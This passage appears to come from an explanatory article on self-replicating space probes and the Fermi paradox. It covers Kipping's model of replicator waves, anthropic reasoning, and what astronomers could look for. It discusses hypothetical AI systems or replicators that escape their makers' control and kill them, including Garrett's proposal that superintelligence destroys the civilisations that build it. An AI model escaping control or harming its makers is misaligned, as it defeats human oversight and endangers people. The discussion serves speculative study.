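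Kipping thinks that, unless launches are extremely rare, we would need a lot of luck to live in a part of the universe the replicators haven't reached, because the universe fills so abruptly. If waves start independently, the share of the universe still empty is e^(−n), where n is the average number of waves that would have reached a given place by now. Ten times as many launches, raising n from 0.69 to 6.9, would therefore cut the empty share from half to 0.1%.

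Philosophers disagree about whether our being alive is evidence that we live in the emptier kind of universe. If we take our existence as given, our survival doesn't favour either kind, because both contain observers who see what we see. Another rule, the *self-indication assumption*, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. With 50% of regions empty in one universe and 0.1% in the other, this rule would favour the half-empty universe by 500 to 1 if both had equally many civilisations in each empty region. But Kipping cautions, according to Centauri Dreams, that a universe with few launches may also have few technological species. If the fuller universe produced ten times as many civilisations in each empty region, the advantage would drop to 50 to 1.

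### A quiet sky with dead makers, or living ones

Even if we could settle all this, we would have learned mainly whether replicators spread, and hardly anything about how they treat their makers. Suppose n runaway replicators have started close enough for us to notice, and each has a chance s of spreading visibly. If they are independent, the chance of a quiet sky is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If 50 replicators each had an independent 1% chance of spreading visibly through space, the chance that we would see none of them would be about 61%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 1 in 70,000. The formula does not include the makers' fate. Replicators that stayed at home would leave us the same sky whether they killed their makers or spared them.

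Replicators with open-ended aims are probably more likely both to kill their makers and to spread, so the absence of visible replicators is some evidence against a long history of such replicators. But we would also expect to see none if hardly anyone had ever built a replicator of any kind, in which case their absence wouldn't tell us how ours would behave.

For the same reason, the silence is hard to explain by supposing that AI systems destroy the civilisations that build them. Ellery cites a 2024 proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that superintelligence might do this before a species has settled other planets. But an AI that outlived its makers and kept spreading would be at least as visible as they would have been. The explanation works only if the AI also dies out or doesn't expand. The first could happen to software that can copy itself but can't maintain a power station, and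 the second could be true of a replicator with modest goals.

### What astronomers could look for

A growing patch of stars that had become dim in visible light and bright in infrared would be strong evidence that a replicator was spreading and building Dyson spheres. Ellery reports that several searches with infrared space telescopes have found none.

To learn about the makers, astronomers would have to find where the patch began. An untouched planetary system there, surrounded by converted stars, would suggest that the replicator had spared or confined its makers. If the replicator had left only a gap that let sunlight reach one planet, the gap would be so small that it would be far harder to recognise. A converted system at the centre wouldn't prove that the makers were dead, because they might have moved or become uploads.

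The solar system may also hold evidence. Ellery thinks visiting probes might have built nuclear reactors on the Moon, which would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. He expects traces of asteroid mining to be harder to tell from natural minerals, because an efficient replicator would leave little waste. If scientists dated such remains to a billion years ago, they would know that a replicator had reached the solar system and left the Earth habitable. They still wouldn't know whether it had escaped its makers' control, or how it had treated them, unless it had left a readable record or a working machine that could answer questions truthfully.
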